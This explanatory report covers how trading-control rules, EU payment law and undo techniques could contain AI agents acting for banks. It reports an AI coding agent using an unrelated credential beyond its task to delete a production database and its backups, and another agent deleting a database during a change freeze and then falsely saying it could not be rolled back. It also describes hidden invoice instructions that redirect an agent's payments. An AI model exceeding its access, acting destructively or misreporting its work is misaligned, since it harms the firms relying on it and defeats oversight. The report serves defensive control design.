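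The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018. It also found that the firm had tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. Banks whose AI agents work across several systems could make the same mistake.

At Knight, old code ran by accident, and at Citigroup a person typed a number in the wrong field, so neither case shows what happens when a machine makes a poor judgement. They are still good evidence about limits, alerts and halts, because a hard limit on total value works whatever caused the error. They give little guidance on how often an AI agent would need such a limit.

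### What ESMA expects since 2026

ESMA and the national supervisors reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, following up on the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. They found that most firms had such controls, but practice varied and was not always robust. ESMA's February 2026 briefing responds to these findings. It is not binding, but in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of supervisory expectations.

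Several of ESMA's expectations would have mattered at Citigroup. Traders shouldn't be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which traders should have to actively dismiss, such as by entering the order again. The risk staff who monitor trading must be independent of the trader. ESMA doesn't consider the head of the trading desk independent enough, or an IT department strong enough to challenge a trader.

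ESMA also says that when a program splits an order into smaller ones, limits must apply to the original order, to each part, and to the running total of the parts. An agent that tries to pay a €60,000 invoice in three instalments of €20,000 poses the same problem. It is easier to solve in trading, where the software that splits an order can track which parts belong together. A bank would have to attach the invoice number to every payment and stop the agent from changing it.

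Firms must test an algorithm again after any material change, which ESMA defines as one that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. ESMA's examples include retraining a machine learning component, changing the logic of the kill switch and replacing an outside supplier or data feed. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An update to the language model inside an agent would presumably count, so a bank that followed this standard couldn't let its supplier replace the model without new tests.

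A firm that relies on a supplier stays fully responsible, as it does under DORA. ESMA expects the firm to be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help. Where one firm's algorithm creates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible. If both trade by algorithm, both have to comply. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice.

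ESMA observes that neither MiFID II nor the technical standard mentions AI. It wants supervisors to check that firms consider their use of AI in the annual self-assessment. Firms should also allow for the risks of trading signals from generative AI and other advanced techniques when they set limits. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* points out that trading systems are not currently high-risk under the AI Act, though ESMA notes that the list of high-risk systems is subject to annual review.

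The briefing is less convincing on explanation. The standard requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. CMS doubts that many AI tools meet this expectation. A language model that chose trades probably wouldn't meet it if ESMA means a true account of each decision, but a firm could meet it with good tests and records if a general understanding is enough.

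### When an exchange cancels trades

A kill function can't undo a trade already made. Only the trading venue can cancel it, unless the buyer and seller agree to reverse it. Article 48 of MiFID II requires exchanges to be able to cancel, change or correct trades in exceptional cases. A companion standard for trading venues covers cancellation when the venue's trading system or volatility controls have malfunctioned. Exchanges also publish rules for obvious errors, which typically require that the trade price was far from a reference price and that the request to cancel was made promptly.

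A trader's mistake often meets none of these conditions. Citigroup's algorithm sold in small portions at prices buyers were willing to pay, and the exchanges' systems were working. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, let the trades stand. After Knight's failure, American exchanges cancelled trades in only the six of the 154 stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%.

Exchanges are reluctant to cancel trades because the other party to each trade did nothing wrong. Someone who bought from Citigroup at 09:05 may have resold the shares at 09:08, and cancelling the first trade would leave that person owing shares they no longer had. The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some investors worse prices and others better ones, so cancelling the trades would have helped some and hurt others. If exchanges routinely cancelled mistakes, firms would also have less reason to prevent them. The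 firm that made the error therefore usually bears the cost, which makes pre-trade limits more valuable than any remedy afterwards.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An order consists of a few standard fields, most of them numbers, and software can compare its price with the market's. A payment also has an amount, but there is no market price to check the account number against. The closest equivalent is a list of approved accounts, such as the one in a decision-rights table. Other actions, such as closing a complaint or writing to a customer, offer even less to measure. Software can count them, but checking the count against a simple limit doesn't show whether any of them was sensible.

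Trading orders also pass through venues that record them and have their own controls. When Citigroup's order went wrong, people across Europe saw prices fall within minutes. But nobody outside a bank sees its agent change customer records, and the bank may not have a single place where it can see or stop the agent's work in email, the customer database and a supplier's software. A halt that only blocks the payment gateway would let the agent keep working in those systems.

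Timing is another difference. Most of Citigroup's remaining order was still waiting when the trader cancelled it, because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. An instant payment waits only seconds. A bank could create a similar delay by holding the agent's larger payments for ten minutes, though this would make them slower.

A mistaken trade can also lose less than a payment to a fraudster, because a firm that buys shares by mistake can sell them again. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value it had traded. At that rate, the loss on €180,000 would be around €6,200. If the same money went to a fraudster's account, the bank or its customer could lose all of it.

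Stopping an agent can also leave a task half done. Suppose an agent is paying the salaries of 200 employees and the bank halts it after 120. Eighty people haven't been paid, and if the agent restarts from the beginning, 120 are paid twice. The trading standard addresses a version of this problem by requiring an orderly shutdown and a plan for open positions. For an agent, the equivalent would be a list of finished and unfinished steps, a person who completes any urgent unfinished steps, and a unique reference on each payment so that the gateway rejects duplicates.

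Limits on amounts and running totals should therefore transfer to payments almost unchanged, as should the requirement for hard blocks that nobody can override. The kill function transfers only in part, because there is less left to cancel. Testing may be the weakest safeguard, because no test can cover all the text people might send an agent, whereas a trading algorithm reads prices and order books.

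### A halt drill

A bank could test how well the trading rules work for its agent by planting faults in a copy of its systems without telling staff in advance when they will occur. Some faults would be obvious, such as payments at ten times the normal pace, and others subtle, such as one altered account number in a hundred. The bank would measure the time to detection, the time from detection to the agent's last action, the amount of money moved and the number of tasks left half done. The test should also include ordinary busy days, such as the end of the month, to see how often the controls stop an agent that is working properly.

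The bank would run separate drills for payments, credit limits and customer records. If losses from the planted payment faults stayed below the limit its board had accepted, and staff could finish interrupted tasks without paying anyone twice, supervisors would have good grounds for applying the trading rules to agents that make payments. If the obvious faults ended within seconds but the subtle ones ran for days, the bank would need better checks on payees more than a faster kill function. If wrong changes to customer records usually went unnoticed, the rules would not transfer to that work, even if staff could stop the agent quickly.

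Supervisors could add evidence from live systems. ESMA already expects trading firms to count how often their pre-trade controls trigger. If banks reported similar counts and noted whether each blocked action was really wrong, supervisors could see how many errors the limits catch. Enforcement cases can't show this, because regulators rarely publish notices about accidents that controls prevented.

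## Undoing payments, credit decisions and system changes

Stopping a faulty agent prevents further damage but doesn't undo what it has already done. No single EU rule requires firms to make their AI systems' actions reversible. The AI Act comes closest by requiring that overseers of high-risk systems can reverse the output, but overturning a system's decision doesn't bring back money that has left the bank. What a firm can undo depends on the law for each kind of action, and some of these laws are meant to prevent reversal.

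A bank rolls back an action by restoring the previous state. It compensates for an action by offsetting it with a second one, such as a refund. An action is irrevocable if law or technology prevents the bank from withdrawing it on its own.

### Payments the payer cannot call back

Under the EU's current payment services directive, PSD2, a payer generally can't cancel a payment order once their bank has received it. If the payment is scheduled for a later date, the payer can cancel it until the end of the previous business day. After that, they can cancel only if the bank agrees. A customer whose AI agent schedules invoice payments for the next day therefore has a few hours to cancel them, and has no time to cancel if the agent pays immediately.

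Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant euro transfers at any hour. These transfers reach the payee's account within ten seconds. EUbusiness' *Settlement in Seconds, Risk in Real Time* (2026), an industry view written for merchants, warns that every control that implicitly relied on a settlement delay stops working. A bank that used to check the day's outgoing payments before the evening batch can't check instant transfers this way, because the money has already reached the payee.

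The law on instant payments also introduced a payee check. Before the payer authorises a euro transfer, the bank must compare the payee's name with the account number and report a match, a close match or no match. The payer can go ahead regardless. In Portugal, the central bank's service checked 404 million payments in its first year, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

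A person sees "no match" as a warning, but an agent may treat it as more text to weigh against the invoice. The bank can fix this with a rule outside the model that holds any payment without a match. In the cash-management example, the invoice probably combined the supplier's name with a fraudster's account number, so this rule would have stopped the €60,000. The rule would fail if the fraudster had opened an account under the supplier's name, or if hidden text had persuaded the agent to enter a different name. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit many payments as a package, as a cash-management agent might well do.

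### Final between banks

When the €60,000 moves from one bank to another, the Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 also protects the transfer. The directive covers payment and securities settlement systems that member states have designated. Each system's rules fix a moment after which no participant or third party can revoke a transfer order. If a bank fails later that day, its insolvency administrator can't reverse the orders that the system has already accepted.

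The fear behind this law dates from 26 June 1974, when German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt. Other banks had paid it Deutsche marks that day but never received the dollars they were due in New York. If an administrator could also reclaim completed payments, no bank that had received one could be sure of keeping the money, nor could any bank it had since paid.

A final transfer stands, but its finality does not determine who bears the loss. The customer can still sue the recipient, and the bank may have to refund the customer from its own funds.

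### When the bank has to refund

PSD2's refund rule for unauthorised payments is the closest thing in EU payment law to undoing a payment. The bank must refund the customer at its own expense by the end of the next business day and restore the account to the state it would have been in without the payment.

In October, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) confirmed how strict the duty is. A fraudster had lured a customer of a Polish bank to a copy of the bank's website, collected her login details and transferred about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent. The Court held that the bank had to refund her first and could then claim the money back, but would have to prove gross negligence. A bank may withhold the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud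 and reports those grounds to the national authority.

Business customers have weaker protection because they can agree that several of PSD2's rules on proof and on sharing losses will not apply to them, and banks often include such a clause in their terms.

If a customer authorises a payment but supplies the wrong account number, the bank isn't liable for the error and only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. The bank in the example would struggle to rely on this rule, because its own agent chose the number on the invoice over the one in the supplier register. The customer could also argue that an instruction to pay suppliers never covered a payment to a fraudster, which would make the payment unauthorised. No reported judgment of the Court of Justice settles how these rules apply to an AI agent.

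### The new Payment Services Regulation

A new regulation will replace much of PSD2, but it isn't law yet. Parliament and the Council agreed the text in the spring. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, found in the Council's voting results that the Council adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief reports that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and the extended payee check will apply after 27 months. If it enters into force in January 2027, the main rules would start around October 2028.

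The best-known change covers consumers manipulated by a fraudster posing as their bank. The bank will have to refund them within 15 business days of receiving their notice and a police report, unless it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence. This wouldn't help the company that lost €60,000, because it isn't a consumer and the fraudster posed as a supplier.

The rules on limits may matter more for agents. According to The Portugal Brief, customers will be able to cap how much they can send by each payment method, per payment or over a period, and banks will not be allowed to change the cap unilaterally. If a customer raises a limit through an app or by phone, the higher limit takes effect after a delay, which is four hours by default. The delay would also apply to an agent that a fraudster has tricked into raising a limit. Customers can switch the delay off, but that change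 is subject to the same delay.

### Reversing a credit decision

Directive 2023/2225, the new consumer credit law, has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give her view, and have a person review the assessment and the decision. These rights go further than Article 22 of the GDPR because they also cover assessments that are only partly automated.

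A review can replace a refusal with an approval, but it can't undo the effects of the delay. If the consumer wanted the loan for a used car and the dealer has since sold it, she no longer needs the loan. Similarly, a bank that wrongly cut a sole trader's credit limit from €25,000 to €10,000 can restore it immediately, but if a payment failed in the meantime, her supplier may now want cash in advance.

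The directive also lets a consumer withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days without giving a reason. She must repay the principal, plus interest for the days she had the money, within 30 days of giving notice. Suppose her own AI agent borrows €5,000 at 9% a year, and she withdraws and repays after 20 days:

€5,000 × 0.09 × 20 / 365 = €24.66

Withdrawing costs her little if the money is still in her account. If the agent has spent it, she has to find €5,000 elsewhere. Only the borrower has this right, so a bank whose agent approves 300 loans it should have refused can't use the directive to withdraw from them. The sole trader can't use it either when she borrows for her business, because the law then doesn't treat her as a consumer.

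### Reversing a change to an IT system

DORA comes closest to imposing a general duty to prepare to undo actions. Its technical standard requires a financial firm to identify how it will abort a system change or recover from one that fails, and who is responsible for doing so. If a bank's coding agent rewrites the payment software, the bank needs a tested way to restore the previous version.

DORA also requires backups. The firm decides which data to copy and how often, based on how critical and confidential the data are, and it must test its restoration procedures periodically. When it restores data on its own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original ones.

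Restoring a backup to undo an agent's changes to a few records also erases everyone else's changes since the backup. Suppose an agent corrupts 40 customer records at 10:00 and the bank notices at 15:00, after staff and customers have made 600 genuine changes. Restoring the 09:00 backup would repair the 40 records but lose the 600 changes. If the database keeps the previous value of every field and a case number for each change, the bank can reverse the agent's changes and keep the other 600. Before reversing a change, the software should check whether someone has already corrected the record by hand.

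DORA doesn't clearly require banks to be able to reverse individual changes an AI agent makes to their data. Changing a customer's address is ordinary use of a system rather than a change to the system, so a bank could have an excellent fall-back plan for its software but no quick way to reverse an agent's database edits.

### Undoing the cash-management example

Each of the agent's three steps needs a different remedy. The table assumes that the credit line costs 8% a year and that the company repays it after ten days.

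| Step | Remedy | Who has to agree | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved €40,000 between the company's accounts | Move it back | The company | Almost nothing |
| Drew €25,000 on the credit line | Repay it | Nobody, under most contracts | About €55 in interest |
| Paid €60,000 by instant transfer | Ask for it back | The receiving bank and usually its customer | Up to €60,000 |

Under European banks' standard procedure, the paying bank sends a request to return the payment, called a recall, and the receiving bank has 15 business days to answer. The receiving bank normally needs its customer's consent before it takes the money out of their account. An honest recipient may agree, but if the recipient is a fraudster, the money will probably have been moved within the hour.

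The remedies also depend on one another. The company's main account was empty at the start, so after the three steps it holds

€40,000 + €25,000 − €60,000 = €5,000

Undoing the first two steps takes €65,000. The company is €60,000 short, the amount of the payment it can't reverse. The bank's systems would accept the transfer back to the savings account at any time, but the company doesn't have enough money to make it. The company also still owes its supplier the original €60,000.

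If the bank accepts responsibility and credits €60,000 to the account, the company can undo the other two steps immediately. The refund doesn't reverse the first payment, and the fraudster keeps that money, but the company is nearly back where it started.

### Pairing each step with an offsetting step

Software engineers met this problem long before AI agents. A travel website may book a flight, a hotel and a car with three companies, and no single database can cancel all three at once. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such long jobs into a "saga", a series of short steps in which each step has a second one that compensates for it. If the job fails after step j, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

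T(1), T(2), …, T(j), C(j), …, C(2), C(1)

Here T(i) is a step and C(i) is the compensating step that offsets it. C(i) doesn't have to restore the exact earlier state. Cancelling a hotel room may leave the customer with a €20 fee, and a refunded payment leaves two entries on the bank statement instead of none.

A step that nothing can offset has to go last. Engineers sometimes call it the pivot, because the job can be abandoned before it but not after. A safer version of the cash-management job would run as follows:

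1. Compare the account number with the approved list and run the payee check. Neither changes anything, so there is nothing to offset.
2. Reserve €40,000 in the savings account. To offset this, release the reservation.
3. Reserve €25,000 on the credit line. To offset this, release it before any interest accrues.
4. Hold the payment until the finance director approves it. If she refuses or the deadline passes, release both reservations.
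5. Move the reserved money, repeat the two checks in step 1, and pay.

The agent in the example had correctly put the payment last, but it lacked a strict check just before the irreversible step. Replacing transfers with reservations also helps, because releasing a reservation is easier than reversing a transfer.

A compensating step can itself fail, for instance because the bank has closed the account in the meantime, so the software must be able to retry it without carrying it out twice. Some jobs also contain two irrevocable steps. If a company has to pay a freight firm and a customs broker, and the second payment fails, the first cannot be undone. The most the agent can do is run all the checks for both payments before making either.

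Ordinary software should run the compensating steps, under limits as strict as those on the agent, because a tool that issues refunds also sends money out. An attacker who can persuade an agent that a legitimate payment was a mistake could use the tool to send the supposed refund to his own account.

### Research on undo for AI agents

Researchers have built several undo systems for agents since 2025, mostly for files and cloud servers. They work well when the software controls everything the agent touches.

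The study of 290 reports about agents damaging users' files also presents a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and lets the agent return to earlier snapshots. The researchers tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In eight of them, the agent noticed and corrected its mistake, and in all 11 the user could still review the changes before they became permanent. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as with an ordinary set-up and interrupted its user less.

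Boyang Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before each risky command. In Yan's tests, the system intercepted every high-risk command and restored every failed state, adding about 1.8 seconds per transaction. These results come from one laboratory set-up and may not hold in a bank's far messier systems, but the delay would hardly matter for most office work.

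The ability to undo actions can make agents more capable as well as safer. *STRATUS* (Yinfang Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems, reversing any repair that makes things worse and trying another. The team fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents on two standard collections of test problems. The design requires every command the agents run to have a faithful undo. Under the same rule, an agent could not make payments, because a payment has no faithful undo.

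Developers often save an AI agent's state and restart it from there when something goes wrong, but the restarted agent may make the same payment twice. Restarting is safe with ordinary programs because they repeat the same request and the bank's system can recognise the duplicate. *ACRFence* (2026) shows that a language model may word the repeated request slightly differently, so that the server treats it as new and pays again. The paper demonstrates this in a small experiment and doesn't measure how often it happens. It proposes recording every irrevocable action outside the agent and making the restarted agent treat those actions as already done. The unique reference that prevents double payments after a halt would also help, provided that the payment gateway, not the agent, assigns it.

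### PocketOS and an undo the agent could delete

PocketOS sells software to car rental companies. In April 2026, according to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent deleted the company's production database. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It searched for another and found one in an unrelated file. Staff had created that credential to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and required no confirmation.

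The hosting company, Railway, stored the backups in the same volume as the database, so the same command deleted them. The newest separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions take effect only after a delay.

Most of this account comes from Crane, who was angry with both suppliers. The agent's widely circulated written admission that it had broken its instructions is weak evidence of why it acted, but the essential facts don't depend on that. PocketOS had backups but couldn't use them when it needed them, because anyone who could delete the database could also delete the backups.

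An AI system must therefore be unable to disable the means of undoing its mistakes. A bank should keep backups under a separate account that no credential on the agent's machines can open, and delay deletions by at least a day. It should also list every credential the agent could find, because a list of only those it was given would have omitted the domain token. DORA's rules on restricted access and separate restoration systems support this approach, although they didn't apply to PocketOS.

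An agent's assessment of whether an action is reversible deserves little trust. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a freeze on changes. It reported to the user, Jason Lemkin, that the deletion couldn't be rolled back, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

### Payments by the customer's own agent

In the cases so far, the agent has belonged to the bank. If the customer uses her own, the bank has to decide whether an order that looks like hers really is. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published by the British security think tank on 2 December, gives an example similar to the misdirected €60,000. A very small business lets its agent pay routine invoices below £1,000, and a fraudster sends one with hidden instructions to use new bank details.

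Under British law, as under PSD2, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and the payer can consent in advance to a series of payments. The bank can argue that the owner consented to the agent's payments when she set it up. She can argue that she consented only to paying her suppliers, and that this payment went to somebody else. RUSI finds the rules unclear on which of these a customer consents to. Under current EU law, the likely outcome depends on what the bank knew.

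| What happened | Did the customer authorise it? | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the login that the agent uses | No | The bank |
| The agent exceeded a limit that the bank had agreed to enforce | Probably not | The bank |
| The agent exceeded a limit that only the customer and the agent's supplier knew about | Disputed | Whoever loses that dispute |
| The agent kept to its limits, but the invoice was forged | Probably yes | The customer |

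The third case may become the most common. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers at an American banking conference discussed the same gap, in which a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Closing this gap would require the payment order to include the customer's limits in a form that the bank's software can check.

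After the Polish judgment, a bank can no longer cite a customer's carelessness to delay refunding an unauthorised payment. A customer who gives an agent her login may well have been careless, but a bank that wants to avoid refunding her will have to argue that she authorised the payment.

Authentication rules make some of these payments harder to send. For most online payments, EU law requires two independent proofs of the payer's identity, such as her phone and her fingerprint. Retailers can skip this for certain payments that they start themselves, like a subscription. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) interprets the Council's text of the new regulation as denying this exemption to purchases that an agent makes at the customer's request. The exemption would still apply if the customer gave the retailer a standing mandate. This is one practitioner's reading of a text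 that isn't yet in force. If it is right, a person will keep approving many of these purchases, with the same risk that she stops reading what she approves. Companies can avoid the two-proof requirement more easily, because supervisors can exempt secure payment channels that only businesses use.

The customer is unlikely to recover the money from the agent's supplier unless her contract provides for it. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. People can claim under them for injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not for a purely financial loss such as a payment to the wrong account.

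Britain has a second route to a refund. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster tricks into sending a payment. The rules define such a scam as one in which the fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades the customer, and RUSI points out that they don't clarify what happens if the fraudster deceives only the customer's software. The planned EU refund for bank impersonation has the same problem, since it applies to a consumer who "was manipulated".

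UK regulators have begun to address customers' AI agents but have not settled who pays. On 30 October, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which the FCA works with the competition, data protection and communications regulators, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026). The joint statement explains how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four regulators will work together. In a letter to ministers dated 16 November, the DRCF (2026) set out what its members expect of firms that bring such agents to market.

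The FCA published its own page a week later. According to Albu, it asks firms to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and where the customer can get help. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments from agents at all, and what liabilities they take on if they do. A bank could reasonably refuse agents it can't identify. That would protect it from disputes, but some customers would then give their agents an ordinary login, and the bank would know even less.

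### What finality is worth

Making agents' payments reversible for a day or so would create problems for suppliers. If a payer can take €60,000 back until tomorrow, the supplier won't ship the goods until then and can't safely use the money to pay wages today, even if it arrived instantly. A dishonest buyer could also collect the goods, blame the agent and take the money back. Gong lists finality, along with common standards, risk controls and records, among the things that allow people to trust financial obligations at scale.

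Card payment systems work even though some payments are reversed. A cardholder can dispute a purchase, often for up to 120 days, and the card networks' rules determine whether the retailer has to return the money. Retailers accept the fees, disputed sales and staff time this involves, and pass much of the cost on in their prices. The arrangement suits many small sales better than a few large invoices between companies.

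According to the EBA and the ECB, customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024. That figure includes losses from people being tricked into paying, and it does not measure the effect of AI agents, but it suggests that the right to ask for money back gives customers little protection in practice.

A payment system can protect the payer without making the payee give back money already received. One way is to refund the victim and leave the original payment in place. In Britain the sending and receiving banks split the cost of most such refunds equally, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its customers. Another is escrow, where a third party holds the money until somebody confirms delivery. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe an escrow system for AI agents in which a specialised agent judges whether the seller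 has delivered what it promised, and the system releases or returns the money accordingly. They warn that an attacker who controls the judging agent controls the money. Escrow also suits a new purchase better than an invoice for goods that have already arrived.

The bank can also delay a payment before it sends it, while the payer can still cancel. A delay is worth its cost if

p × q × L > d

where p is the chance that the payment is wrong, q is the share of errors that someone catches during the delay, L is the loss that the payer would not recover, and d is what the delay costs. Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong, a four-hour delay catches 40% of the errors, and the payer never recovers 80% of the money. For a €60,000 invoice, the delay saves

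0.001 × 0.40 × €48,000 = €19.20

It saves 16 cents on a €500 invoice. With these numbers, a bank would delay its agent's large payments and send the small ones immediately. It would probably also treat payments to new payees differently, because p is higher for them.

Nobody has published good values for p, q or L for payments made by agents. Banks could estimate L by recording how long after the payment they sent each recall request and how much money came back. If most of the money comes back when the bank asks within ten minutes and hardly any after an hour, fast detection matters more than a longer right of recall. To measure q, a bank could warn its customers, then randomly delay its agent's payments to new payees by zero minutes, ten minutes or four hours, and count the errors caught and the suppliers who complained. The calculation should also include payees' losses from false claims.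 Britain's reimbursement scheme, now two years old, is the best place to look for these losses, because a rise in false claims there would be the clearest warning that a general right to reverse agents' payments would lead to them too.
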